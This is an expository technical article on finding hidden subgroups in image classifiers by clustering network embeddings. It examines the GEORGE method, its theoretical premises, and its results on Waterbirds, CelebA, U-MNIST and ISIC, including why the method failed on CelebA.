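# Finding hidden subgroups by clustering a model's embeddings when the spurious attribute is entangled

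## What problem does clustering embeddings try to solve?

A classifier may learn to rely on a property that happens to accompany a class in its training examples, such as the scenery behind an animal, instead of on the animal itself. Relying on this spurious correlation does no harm while it holds but causes errors where it breaks. The best-known remedies need someone to label which examples break the correlation. One family of methods tries to avoid this labelling by clustering the embeddings, or internal representations, that a trained network computes for the examples, and using the clusters in place of human labels.

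The usual test case is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set about 95% of each type appears on its usual background. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, give the counts:

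| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that classifies each image by its background alone is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95.0%, and wrong on the other 240. Real networks do better than this rule, but they can also combine high average accuracy with many errors on a small group. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. They weighted each combination in the average by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose only 1.2 points. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, the same network's average accuracy was only 1.6 points lower, at 95.7%, while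 its accuracy on the worst combination was 21.3%.

The *class* is what the model has to predict, which in Waterbirds is the type of bird. A *core feature* is a property that defines the class and stays predictive after deployment, such as the bird's beak or plumage. A *spurious attribute*, here the background, correlates with the class in the training data but not in general. A *group* consists of all examples that share one class and one value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four. In a *minority group*, the spurious attribute has a value that usually goes with another class. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group where it is lowest.

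Standard training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. It picks the model f that minimises the average loss over all n training examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the prediction for input xᵢ is from its label yᵢ. Groups do not enter the formula, and 56 images carry the weight of 56 images. The network that scored 60.0% had in fact fitted every training image in every group, and its failure appeared only on new ones.

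An *embedding* is the vector that a network computes for an input, usually taken from the second-to-last layer. In a ResNet-50, it has 2,048 entries. The last layer is a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of these entries for each class and picks the class with the highest sum.

### Two remedies that need group labels

ERM minimises the average loss over all examples, whereas group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) computes the average loss within each group and minimises the largest of these. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps one weight per group. At each step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with a high loss therefore have more influence on training. Once a large network fits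 every training image, however, the loss is near zero in all groups and the worst-group objective has nothing left to improve. On the face dataset CelebA, group DRO with default settings scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as ERM. It needed a strong penalty on the network's weights or early stopping to work. With tuned settings it reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, against 63.7% for a similarly tuned ERM model, but its average accuracy was lower, at 93.5% against 97.0%.

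DFR (deep feature reweighting) replaces only a network's last layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train with ERM as usual, discard the final layer, and fit a new one on a small dataset in which all groups have the same size. They build that dataset from a labelled validation set by keeping all of the smallest group and cutting the others down to match, which leaves 4 × 133 = 532 images on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Replacing the last layer can work only if the embedding already contains the core feature, which they checked separately. An ERM model with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds images reached 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, which showed that the network had learned the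 bird features well enough but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

### Missing labels and hidden stratification

Both remedies require group labels. On Waterbirds the labels are already known, because the researchers placed the backgrounds themselves. Elsewhere someone has to annotate the data, which Chakraborty and colleagues describe as slow and expensive. Rare groups take even more work. If waterbirds on land turn up at their training rate of 1.2%, an annotator has to go through more than 11,000 images to collect 133 of them. The Waterbirds validation set contains that many only because its makers deliberately balanced it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared correction methods on small datasets whose validation data had the same skew as the training data, and found that the validation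 data contained too few minority examples to tune the methods reliably.

Often nobody even knows which attribute to label. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87, meaning that it scored a random positive image above a random negative one 87% of the time; guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. A radiologist who reviewed the missed cases noticed that many had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain in the picture and 0.77 without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients already under treatment, rather than on untreated patients, whose lives may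 depend on the diagnosis.

*Hidden stratification* occurs when a class contains unrecognised subsets and a model performs much worse on some of them than its overall performance suggests. Such subsets can also explain a performance gap between known groups. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known gap in pneumothorax detection between male and female patients and attributed a large part of it to chest drains, since no significant gap remained once the data were balanced by drain. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related collapse in performance on particular diagnostic findings in newer models that process both images and text.

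### The datasets

Six datasets recur in the experiments on clustering.

| Dataset | Class to predict | Hidden attribute | Hard group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | waterbirds on land: 56 of 4,795 |
| CelebA | blond or not blond | gender | blond men: 1,387 of 162,770 |
| Colored MNIST | digit 0–4 or 5–9 | colour of the digit | digits in the unusual colour: about 1% in one version |
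| U-MNIST | digit 0–4 or 5–9 | which digit it is | the 8s: 1.2% of their class |
| ISIC | benign or malignant skin lesion | coloured patch in the picture | benign lesions without a patch: about half of the benign images |
| UrbanCars | urban or country car | background, and an object beside the car | both attributes misleading: 0.25% of each class |

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. Among people who are not blond, the training set is close to even, with 71,629 women and 66,874 men. Among blond people it has 22,880 women and 1,387 men, so gender is a strong cue only in the blond class.

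Colored MNIST exists in several versions, so comparing accuracies across papers requires checking which version each one used. In the original, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a quarter of the class labels are deliberately wrong and the colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, so colour predicts the label better than the digit does. Chakraborty and colleagues use a version that ties colour to class in 99% of images.

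*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced the clustering method GEORGE and brought U-MNIST and ISIC into this literature. U-MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits with 95% of the 8s removed, so one part of a class is rare, but there is no spurious feature such as a background. ISIC is a real medical dataset. The coloured patches appear in benign images and make them very easy to classify. About half of the images without a patch show lesions that doctors could diagnose only with a biopsy.

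UrbanCars has two spurious attributes, the background and an object beside the car. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) pasted each car onto an urban or country background and added an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each attribute matches the class 95% of the time, independently of the other. Both match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the images of a class, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, which is ten of the 4,000 images per class. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that ERM reaches 98.5% accuracy on data with the training proportions but 20.0% on the worst group.

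### From embeddings to groups

Clustering methods are based on the hope that a network trained only on class labels still places hidden subgroups in different regions of its embedding. If so, an algorithm can split each class into clusters and pass them to group DRO or DFR as *pseudo-groups*, inferred groups used in place of the true group labels. Pseudo-groups may not have to be exact. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues gave group DRO the attribute "wearing lipstick" instead of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes, and still got 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% using the correct attribute and 37.8% using ERM.

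Sohoni and colleagues argue that if a model is more accurate on one subgroup of a class than on another, the two must lie at least partly in different places in the embedding. The model's prediction depends only on the embedding, so it would be equally accurate on both subgroups if they had the same distribution there. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found early evidence of separation in the chest X-rays. When they clustered the network's features for the pneumothorax cases, drains were present in 17% of a high-error cluster and 84% of a low-error one. The same procedure found little difference on a set of bone X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one.

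The algorithm they used, k-means, is the simplest of the common choices. The user picks a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts with k centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each round lowers the total squared distance between points and their centres or leaves it unchanged. The result can depend on where the centres started.

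A Gaussian mixture model treats the data as draws from k bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, size and shape. To fit the model, the algorithm alternates between computing the probability that each point came from each cloud and re-estimating the clouds with those probabilities as weights. The clouds can be long and thin or differ in size, which k-means handles badly, and a point between two clouds can belong partly to both.

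Neither algorithm checks whether the data contain any gaps. K-means will cut a single round cloud in half if asked for two clusters. It also tends to miss small clusters, because the total squared distance depends mostly on where the bulk of the points lie. This makes it harder to find minority groups, which are small by definition. For two round clouds of equal width, with 5% of the points in the smaller one, the centres must be about 3.7 standard deviations apart before separating the clouds reduces the total more than cutting both through the middle. Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters even when these were visibly well separated.

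A gap in accuracy between two subgroups also doesn't guarantee that their embeddings form separate clusters. The embeddings can overlap almost entirely and still differ in how many points fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) calls clustering embeddings to find subgroups paradoxical, since training pushes networks to discard variation that is irrelevant to the task. This objection seems weaker for a spurious attribute than for something like a scanner setting unrelated to the diagnosis, because a spurious attribute helps predict the training labels, so keeping it can reduce the loss that ERM minimizes. But the embedding also keeps much other variation. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) trained sets of representative points, called prototypes,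 within each Waterbirds class. One prototype gathered gulls standing upright, on a wide range of backgrounds, and another gathered compact diving birds.

An attribute is *entangled* when it is present in the embedding but does not form clusters of its own. This can happen because the embeddings for its different values overlap, or because variation in pose, species and other features is larger. If the attribute is entangled, what do the clusters contain, and does retraining on them still help the worst group?

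## How does GEORGE turn an embedding into groups, and what does its guarantee assume?

GEORGE first trains an ordinary ERM classifier, then clusters its embeddings within each class to form pseudo-groups. It uses these pseudo-groups to train a second network with group DRO. No step uses true group labels, not even the choice of which version of the second network to keep.

### The algorithm

After ERM training, GEORGE runs every training image through the network and stores its embedding. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) also describes taking embeddings instead from BiT, a network already trained on a large general collection of images. This avoids the first round of training, but general-purpose features may lack information that matters for the task.

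Embeddings with thousands of entries are hard to cluster, because distances between points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. GEORGE therefore shrinks them in one of two ways. UMAP, a general-purpose method, links each point to its nearest neighbours and looks for a layout in a few dimensions that keeps neighbours together. It preserves neighbourhoods much better than long distances, so the width of a gap in a UMAP plot means little. The other option keeps a single number per example, the *loss component*. In a two-class task, the difference between the last layer's two class scores is

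(w₁ − w₀)·h + (b₁ − b₀),

where h is the embedding and the w's and b's are the layer's weights and constants. The decision boundary consists of all embeddings for which this difference is zero. The loss component is the part of h perpendicular to that boundary, in other words its extent along w₁ − w₀. It shows how strongly the model favours one class and drops everything else in the embedding.

GEORGE then fits a Gaussian mixture model to each class separately. Since the number of subgroups is unknown, it tries every k from 2 to 10 and keeps the k with the highest average *silhouette score*. For a point i, let a(i) be the mean distance to the other points in its own cluster, and b(i) the mean distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The score is

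s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)).

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1. A point at an average distance of 1 from its own cluster and 4 from the next one scores 0.75, and a point equally far from both scores 0. The score is undefined for k = 1 because b(i) needs a second cluster, so GEORGE splits every class into at least two clusters, whether or not the class contains subgroups. A high score also doesn't require a gap between clusters. For example, points spread evenly along a line and cut in the middle score 0.63 on average.

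The usual clustering algorithms tend to miss small clusters, so GEORGE adds a step called overclustering. It splits each cluster into five and keeps the sub-clusters that score better than the original. A NeurIPS reviewer found the clustering step "somewhat intricate" and asked how much the results depended on its details. Sohoni and colleagues replied that reasonable changes to the settings caused no significant drop in performance.

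Group DRO trains the second network using the clusters from all classes as its groups. GEORGE takes about two to three times as long as ERM. Group DRO is sensitive to when training stops, so GEORGE also assigns the validation images to clusters and keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the worst cluster. Poor clusters can therefore harm both the training and the choice of checkpoint. On Waterbirds, GEORGE reached 83.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 60.7% for ERM and 90.7% for group DRO with true group labels.

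### The model of the data

Sohoni and colleagues justify clustering with a simple model of how the data arise. Each example has a vector Z of binary attributes, and each distinct value of Z is a subclass. The example's features V come from a Gaussian distribution that depends on Z. An unknown function g turns these features into the network's input, X = g(V). The class label Y depends on only some of the attributes. In Waterbirds, Z₁ could stand for the type of bird and Z₂ for the background, with Y = Z₁. The attributes may depend on each other, and a dependence between Z₁ and Z₂ is a spurious correlation. The training set contains X and Y but not Z or V.

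The Gaussian assumption limits which sets of examples can count as a subclass. Without a restriction like this, a method that guards against the worst subgroup would have to guard against every possible subset, including the set of all the model's errors.

The GEORGE paper illustrates how ERM fails with four Gaussians at the corners of a rectangle. Each Gaussian is a subclass; the upper two form one class and the lower two form the other. Two diagonally opposite subclasses are common, and the other two are rare. Logistic regression trained with ERM learns a diagonal boundary that misclassifies the rare subclasses, while the boundary with the lowest worst-subclass loss is horizontal.

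To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the core feature has a mean of +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and the background feature has a mean of +2 on water and −2 on land. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and 95% of each class appears on its usual background. One classifier adds the two features and predicts "waterbird" if the sum is positive. Another uses only the core feature.

| Group | Mean (core, background) | Share of its class | Accuracy using the sum | Accuracy using the core feature |
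|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | (1, 2) | 95% | 98.3% | 84.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | (1, −2) | 5% | 24.0% | 84.1% |
| Landbirds on land | (−1, −2) | 95% | 98.3% | 84.1% |
| Landbirds on water | (−1, 2) | 5% | 24.0% | 84.1% |
| Average over all examples | | | 94.6% | 84.1% |

For waterbirds on land, the sum has a mean of 1 − 2 = −1, which is on the wrong side of zero. But few straight boundaries through the centre have a higher average accuracy than the diagonal one, so training for average accuracy produces that boundary or one close to it. Training for the worst group produces a boundary that uses only the core feature, because any weight on the background lowers accuracy for two of the four groups. This lowers average accuracy by 10.5 points and raises accuracy on the rare groups by 60 points. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not help ERM, because these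 figures already assume exact knowledge of the distribution.

### Estimating a subclass's loss without its labels

Group DRO needs the average loss on each subclass, which seems impossible to compute without knowing the members. Lemma 1 of the GEORGE paper gets around this by reweighting. Take a class y with n training examples and a subclass c within it. Give each example the weight

w_c(x) = p(x | c) / p(x | y),

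which compares how common such an input is in the subclass with how common it is in the whole class. The estimated loss is the weighted average

R̃_c = (1/n) Σ w_c(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), y).

By Bayes' rule, the weight equals the probability that the example belongs to subclass c, divided by c's share of the class. If that share is 5%, an example that certainly belongs to c gets a weight of 20, one with a 50% chance of belonging gets 10, and one that certainly doesn't belong gets 0. When the weighted loss is averaged over the whole class, p(x | y) cancels and leaves the true subclass loss R_c. By Lemma 1, the difference between R̃_c and R_c is of order 1/√n.

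Theorem 1 covers the realistic case in which the densities are estimated. If training finds the model with the lowest worst-subclass loss under those estimates, then with high probability its true worst-subclass loss exceeds the best achievable one by an amount of order 1/√n. Group DRO has the same rate when it is given the true subclass labels, which GEORGE doesn't have.

The rate omits a constant that matters for rare groups. If the waterbirds on land are well separated from those on water, R̃_c for the land group is effectively an average over its 56 training images, which has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points when the error rate is near one half.

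The reviewer who questioned the clustering step also asked whether the theory had practical relevance. Sohoni and colleagues answered with a simulation from a known Gaussian mixture, in which the difference between R̃_c and R_c shrank in proportion to n^(−0.506), almost exactly the predicted n^(−0.5). This is decent evidence for the lemma, but the doubtful step is estimating the distribution from an embedding, as GEORGE must, and the simulation skipped that step by using the true distribution. Theorem 1 covers that step by assuming that each subclass is a distinct Gaussian, that the right feature space is available, and that the number of Gaussians is known.

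### Premise: each subclass is a distinct Gaussian

The theorem relies on a result by Ashtiani, Harvey and colleagues (2017) for estimating the densities. *Near-optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Learning of Gaussian Mixtures* proves that learning a mixture of k Gaussians in d dimensions takes on the order of kd²/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. Here ε is the error in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For two Gaussians and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 840 million examples in 2,048 dimensions and 800 in two. These figures are only orders of magnitude, but they show why GEORGE needs dimensionality reduction. The running time of the paper's method also grows exponentially with d and k. GEORGE instead uses an ordinary fitting algorithm, which is fast but can return a poor solution.

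This result also covers only the mixture as a whole. Two mixtures can have almost the same overall density and still consist of different Gaussians. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) notes that recovering the individual components can therefore take a number of examples exponential in k, unless the components are separated. *Optimal rates for finite mixture estimation* (2015) shows that for any fixed mixture, the error in the components eventually shrinks as 1/√n. But if the data come from two nearly identical components, the best rate that holds across all such cases is n^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times as much data instead of four times. The guarantee of order 1/√n thus seems best read as applying only once there is enough data, and the amount needed grows as the subclasses overlap more.

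Overlap between subclasses is the simplest kind of entanglement, and it is a bigger problem for the algorithm than for the theorem. The weights in Lemma 1 are fractional, so an ambiguous example counts partly towards each subclass, but GEORGE puts every example into exactly one cluster. Better clustering cannot fix the resulting errors. If two Gaussians of equal width have centres two standard deviations apart, and the smaller one has 5% of the examples, even someone who knew both Gaussians exactly and assigned each example to the likelier one would find only 32% of the minority, and 29% of the resulting cluster would come from the majority.

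Other entangled attributes violate the assumption that each group is a single Gaussian. Suppose images with one value of the attribute form two Gaussian clouds at opposite corners of a square, and images with the other value form two more at the remaining corners. A flexible classifier can identify the attribute perfectly, but no straight line separates the two values. A mixture model with one component per group will tend to join neighbouring corners, so each cluster contains both groups in equal parts.

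Allowing more general shapes makes the problem much harder. *Tight Bounds on the Hardness of Learning Simple Nonparametric Mixtures* (2022) studies two components in one dimension, each a blend of equal-width Gaussians whose centres lie within an interval. Even if the two intervals are known and do not overlap, estimating each component to within ε takes more examples than any fixed power of 1/ε. Clusters with wide gaps between them would still be easy to find, but the theorem depends on a precise estimate of each subclass's density, and that becomes infeasible.

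### Premise: the right features are available

The model's Gaussians are in the space of V, but the network only receives X = g(V). Sohoni and colleagues write that the network must be powerful enough to approximately invert g for clustering to work. They compare two small networks trained to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The individual digits form well-separated clusters in the embedding of a convolutional network, but not in that of a simpler, fully connected network. Both networks were trained on the same images and labels, so whether an attribute is entangled depends on the network as well as the data.

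The inputs can determine the features under some conditions. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) assumes that the features follow a Gaussian mixture and that the map from features to inputs is piecewise linear and meets a mild one-to-one condition. The distribution of inputs then determines the number of Gaussians, their weights and their shapes, up to a linear change of coordinates and a shift. But the result assumes unlimited data, and it doesn't imply that a classifier trained with ERM finds those features.

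Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) studied a setting closer to GEORGE's in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. They proved that a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss, recovers the underlying features up to a linear map if training reaches the global optimum and the data fit their assumed model of how the data are generated. In simulations with 100 classes, a linear map from the embedding explained 99.8% of the variation in the underlying features when there were five and 82.1% when there were twenty. The figure for five features fell to 65.5% when the examples of each class lay very close together.

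Their theorem gives GEORGE only limited support, because it models each class as a single round cluster around a class vector, with no subclasses inside it. It also requires many class vectors that are spread out. Waterbirds has two classes, and two class vectors determine only one direction. Training on two classes favors keeping information that helps along that direction, with no comparable pressure to keep the rest. If the network drops the attribute entirely, the premise fails completely and no clustering algorithm can recover the groups.

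Recovery up to a linear map would be enough for Theorem 1, since a linear map turns Gaussians into Gaussians, but it is not quite enough for the algorithm. The map may stretch the direction in which pose varies and shrink the one in which the background varies. UMAP and the silhouette score both use distances, so the same information can give different clusters depending on its scale. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the embedding, can therefore predict an attribute that doesn't determine the clusters because other variation outweighs it.

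### Premise: the number of components is known

In GEORGE's model, a subclass is a combination of all the attributes, including irrelevant ones. Waterbirds, for example, differ in background, species, pose and size. Ten binary attributes give 1,024 possible subclasses, but the initial search considers at most ten clusters per class. The algorithm therefore has to merge most subclasses, and the silhouette score does not favour merges that keep different backgrounds apart. If waterbirds form visibly separate clusters of gulls and ducks, the highest-scoring split may well be by species, with land backgrounds scattered across both clusters. Entanglement with other attributes thus breaks the premise that clusters match subclasses, even when each subclass is a perfect Gaussian.

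Estimating the number of clusters, k, from the data can be unreliable. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) analyses what happens when the true components differ in shape from those in the model, and cites an earlier observation that fitted mixtures then usually have too many components. This happens because a slightly lopsided cloud looks like one Gaussian in a small sample, but with enough data two Gaussians fit it better. GEORGE chooses k by silhouette score and not by fit, so these results don't apply to it directly, but they do rule out letting the mixture model choose k instead.

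*Identifiability and optimal rates of convergence for parameters of multiple types* (2015) shows that fitting even one Gaussian too many can slow the estimation of the components from a rate of n^(−1/2) to n^(−1/8). At the slower rate, halving the error takes 256 times as much data. A few extra clusters may be harmless in practice if each contains mostly one group, but Theorem 1 does not cover GEORGE's overclustering step, which deliberately looks for additional clusters.

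### Does an accuracy gap imply separate groups?

The guarantee's premises are demanding, but Sohoni and colleagues' argument that a gap in accuracy implies different embeddings does not depend on them, and it can be made quantitative. Let S be the region of embedding space in which the model predicts the correct class. The accuracy on a subclass is the probability that the embedding of an example from that subclass falls in S, so the total variation distance between two subclasses' embedding distributions is at least the gap in their accuracy.

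In the paper's example, two subclasses of equal size have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6. With 500 inputs from each, the model gets 50 of the first subclass wrong and 200 of the second, so the second accounts for 80% of the errors. Knowing only whether the model erred therefore gives a good guess at the subclass.

This argument depends heavily on the two subclasses being the same size. Suppose the accuracies stay the same but the weaker subclass makes up only 5% of the class, or 50 examples out of 1,000. The model then makes 95 errors on the majority and 20 on the minority, so the minority's share of the errors drops to 20/115, or about 17%. That is still more than its 5% share of the class, but a cluster made up of the errors would be about five-sixths majority examples. Even if the model got every minority example wrong, the minority would account for only 50 of 145 errors. For the 20 minority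 errors to make up half the total, the majority's error rate would have to fall to 2.1%. These methods are meant to find rare groups, so the equal-sized example makes the argument look stronger than it is.

Subclasses can also have different distributions without forming separate clusters. Suppose the loss component of each subclass follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 then put the two centres 1.03 standard deviations apart. Two Gaussians of equal size and width merge into a single hump unless their centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart, so a histogram of the loss component would show no gap.

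The argument also has a problem on the training set, where GEORGE does its clustering. A large network can classify every training image correctly, as Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 did on Waterbirds. Accuracy is then 100% on both subclasses, so the implication does not apply because it requires a difference in accuracy, although the network's confidence may still differ between them.

Embeddings can separate subgroups even when the model is equally accurate on them, which helps GEORGE. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into five pairs such as "airplane or dog". Yang and colleagues trained a network on the five merged labels until the embeddings of each pair had almost shrunk to a point. The little variation that remained still separated the original classes. They reduced the embeddings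 to two dimensions, ran k-means with k = 2 within each pair, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten labels. The classifier's predictions matched the original test labels more than 93% of the time, about as often as those of a network of the same type trained on the original ten labels.

Yang and colleagues also proved, for a small network trained on a mixture of Gaussians, that clusters with the same label can remain separable in the hidden layer. Their experiment supports clustering embeddings better than the proof does, but it is a favourable case because airplanes and dogs are equally common in CIFAR-10 and look very different, and the experimenters knew that each pair contained two classes. In bird images, the background is only one of many things that vary within a class, and the group of interest may hold 5% of the images.

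The accuracy-gap argument covers less than its wording suggests, because the region S ends at the decision boundary. It guarantees a difference between groups only in the direction perpendicular to that boundary, which is the direction of the model's output. Anything that makes an image hard to classify moves its embedding toward the boundary, so a waterbird on land can end up next to a blurred waterbird on water, and the loss component cannot separate them. Splitting a class on the loss component sorts it into easy and hard examples, which match the groups only to the extent that the spurious attribute is what makes examples hard.

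Recent results suggest that splitting a class by difficulty often matches its hidden groups well, but unevenly. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) divides each class into an easy and a hard branch. On a version of Colored MNIST where colour is the main source of difficulty, 98.7% of the digits in their class's usual colour went to the easy branch and 83.7% of the others went to the hard one. When the method split the data more finely, the hard branches held 75.1% of the landbirds on water, 60.3% of the blond men in CelebA and 44.7% of the 8s in U-MNIST. These figures measure the share of each group that a branch contained, and a branch can contain most of a small group and still consist mainly of other examples. In the CelebA training set, 60.3% of the blond men is 836 people. If 3.7% of the blond women were in the same branch, they would outnumber those men.

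## What did GEORGE's clusters contain, and why did it fail on CelebA?

GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy on three of the four datasets Sohoni and colleagues tested, but on CelebA it stayed almost 36 points below group DRO with true group labels. The figures below are averages over ten training runs with different random seeds, or five for CelebA. For ISIC, they are AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one from the group.

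| Dataset and metric | ERM | GEORGE | Group DRO with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| U-MNIST, worst-group accuracy | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| ISIC, lesions without a patch, AUROC | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| ISIC, biopsied lesions, AUROC | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

GEORGE's Waterbirds score depends heavily on how the validation images are weighted when choosing a checkpoint. Sohoni and colleagues got 76.2% by weighting these images to match the training proportions, so waterbirds on land counted for very little. When they left the images at their actual, more balanced frequencies, GEORGE reached 83.3%. Choosing the checkpoint by true group accuracy added only half a point more. On CelebA, choosing it that way raised GEORGE from 53.7% to 54.9%, so a badly chosen checkpoint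 doesn't explain the failure.

### The contents of the clusters

For each hard group, Sohoni and colleagues looked for the cluster that matched it best. *Precision* is the share of the cluster that belongs to the group, and *recall* is the share of the group that falls in the cluster. The precision and recall values below are thresholds, not averages. The best cluster exceeded them in the stated share of runs.

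| Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | Share of runs | Input to the clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 80% | UMAP |
| Lesions without a patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 | 100% | UMAP |
| Biopsied lesions | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 70% | UMAP |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 100% | loss component |
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 100% | loss component |
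| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 100% | loss component |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 | 100% | BiT embedding |

On U-MNIST the clustering worked roughly as intended. The 8s made up more than half of the cluster that best captured them, and retraining closed about 60% of the gap between ERM and group DRO with true labels. In 60% of the runs, GEORGE also split the 7s into two clusters by handwriting style. One style had a bar through the stem, and accuracy on this unlabelled group was below 90%, which is worse than on the 8s.

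The number of clusters also affected worst-group accuracy, which was 96.3% with five clusters per class but 90.8%, below ERM, with 100. U-MNIST is an easy test, however. A network has to use a digit's shape to classify it, so its embeddings are likely to separate the digits. Classifying birds doesn't require the network to separate images of the same bird against different backgrounds.

### Sorting by difficulty on Waterbirds

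The three clusters with the lowest precision all come from the loss component. GEORGE chooses its input automatically by silhouette score, and according to the paper's appendix, it chose the loss component for both Waterbirds and CelebA. On these two datasets, it therefore reduced each image's 2,048 numbers to one before clustering, so it could only divide each class into ranges of difficulty. It also skipped its overclustering step, which tends to make strange cuts in one-dimensional data.

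The network that supplied the embeddings was trained with a strong penalty on its weights, which spread the examples further apart in this direction. The penalty also makes it hard for the network to memorise rare training images, so it gets many of them wrong even during training. Sohoni and colleagues admit that clustering on the loss component comes close to "just picking the examples that the original network got wrong". They call this crude but effective when a spurious feature causes most of the errors.

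The Waterbirds clusters fit that description. At the thresholds in the table, the best cluster for waterbirds on land contains 51 of the 56 such images, together with about 217 of waterbirds on water. So about four-fifths of the images in the cluster have the usual background, and were presumably hard for some other reason.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler method that finds much the same images without clustering. The method trains a network briefly, collects the training images it misclassifies, and trains a second network on data that contains many copies of them. On Waterbirds, the misclassified images included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Based on the proportions in the paper, waterbirds on land made up about 26% of the misclassified waterbirds, compared with at least 19% of GEORGE's cluster. The second network reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy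 with settings tuned on group-labelled validation data. GEORGE reached 83.8% when it used such data only to choose a checkpoint.

The gain on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that land and water backgrounds form clusters. A two-dimensional UMAP layout would have been better suited to finding such clusters, but on Waterbirds it gave lower silhouette scores and lower worst-group accuracy than the loss component. The gain does support the claims that an unusual background makes a bird hard to classify and that giving hard images extra weight helps.

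### A cluster with 14% blond men

At the thresholds in the table, GEORGE's best cluster for blond men contains about 1,220 of the 1,387 men and 7,500 blond women, a third of all the blond women in the training set. Group DRO sees only the cluster's average loss,

L = 0.14 L(men) + 0.86 L(women).

Lowering the women's average loss by 0.16 reduces L about as much as lowering the men's by 1. Even if group DRO puts all its weight on this cluster, 86% of that weight goes to women whose hair colour was hard for the first network to classify. A model could also misclassify every man in the cluster and still be 86% accurate on it, if it classified every woman correctly.

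This dilution is surely part of the problem, but I doubt it is the whole problem, and the results of Liu and colleagues suggest the same. Their first network's errors on CelebA included 94.7% of the blond men, but only about 11% of the blond people it misclassified were men. That group was no purer than GEORGE's cluster, yet their second network reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy. Even 14% is far more than the 0.9% of the total weight that blond men have in ERM.

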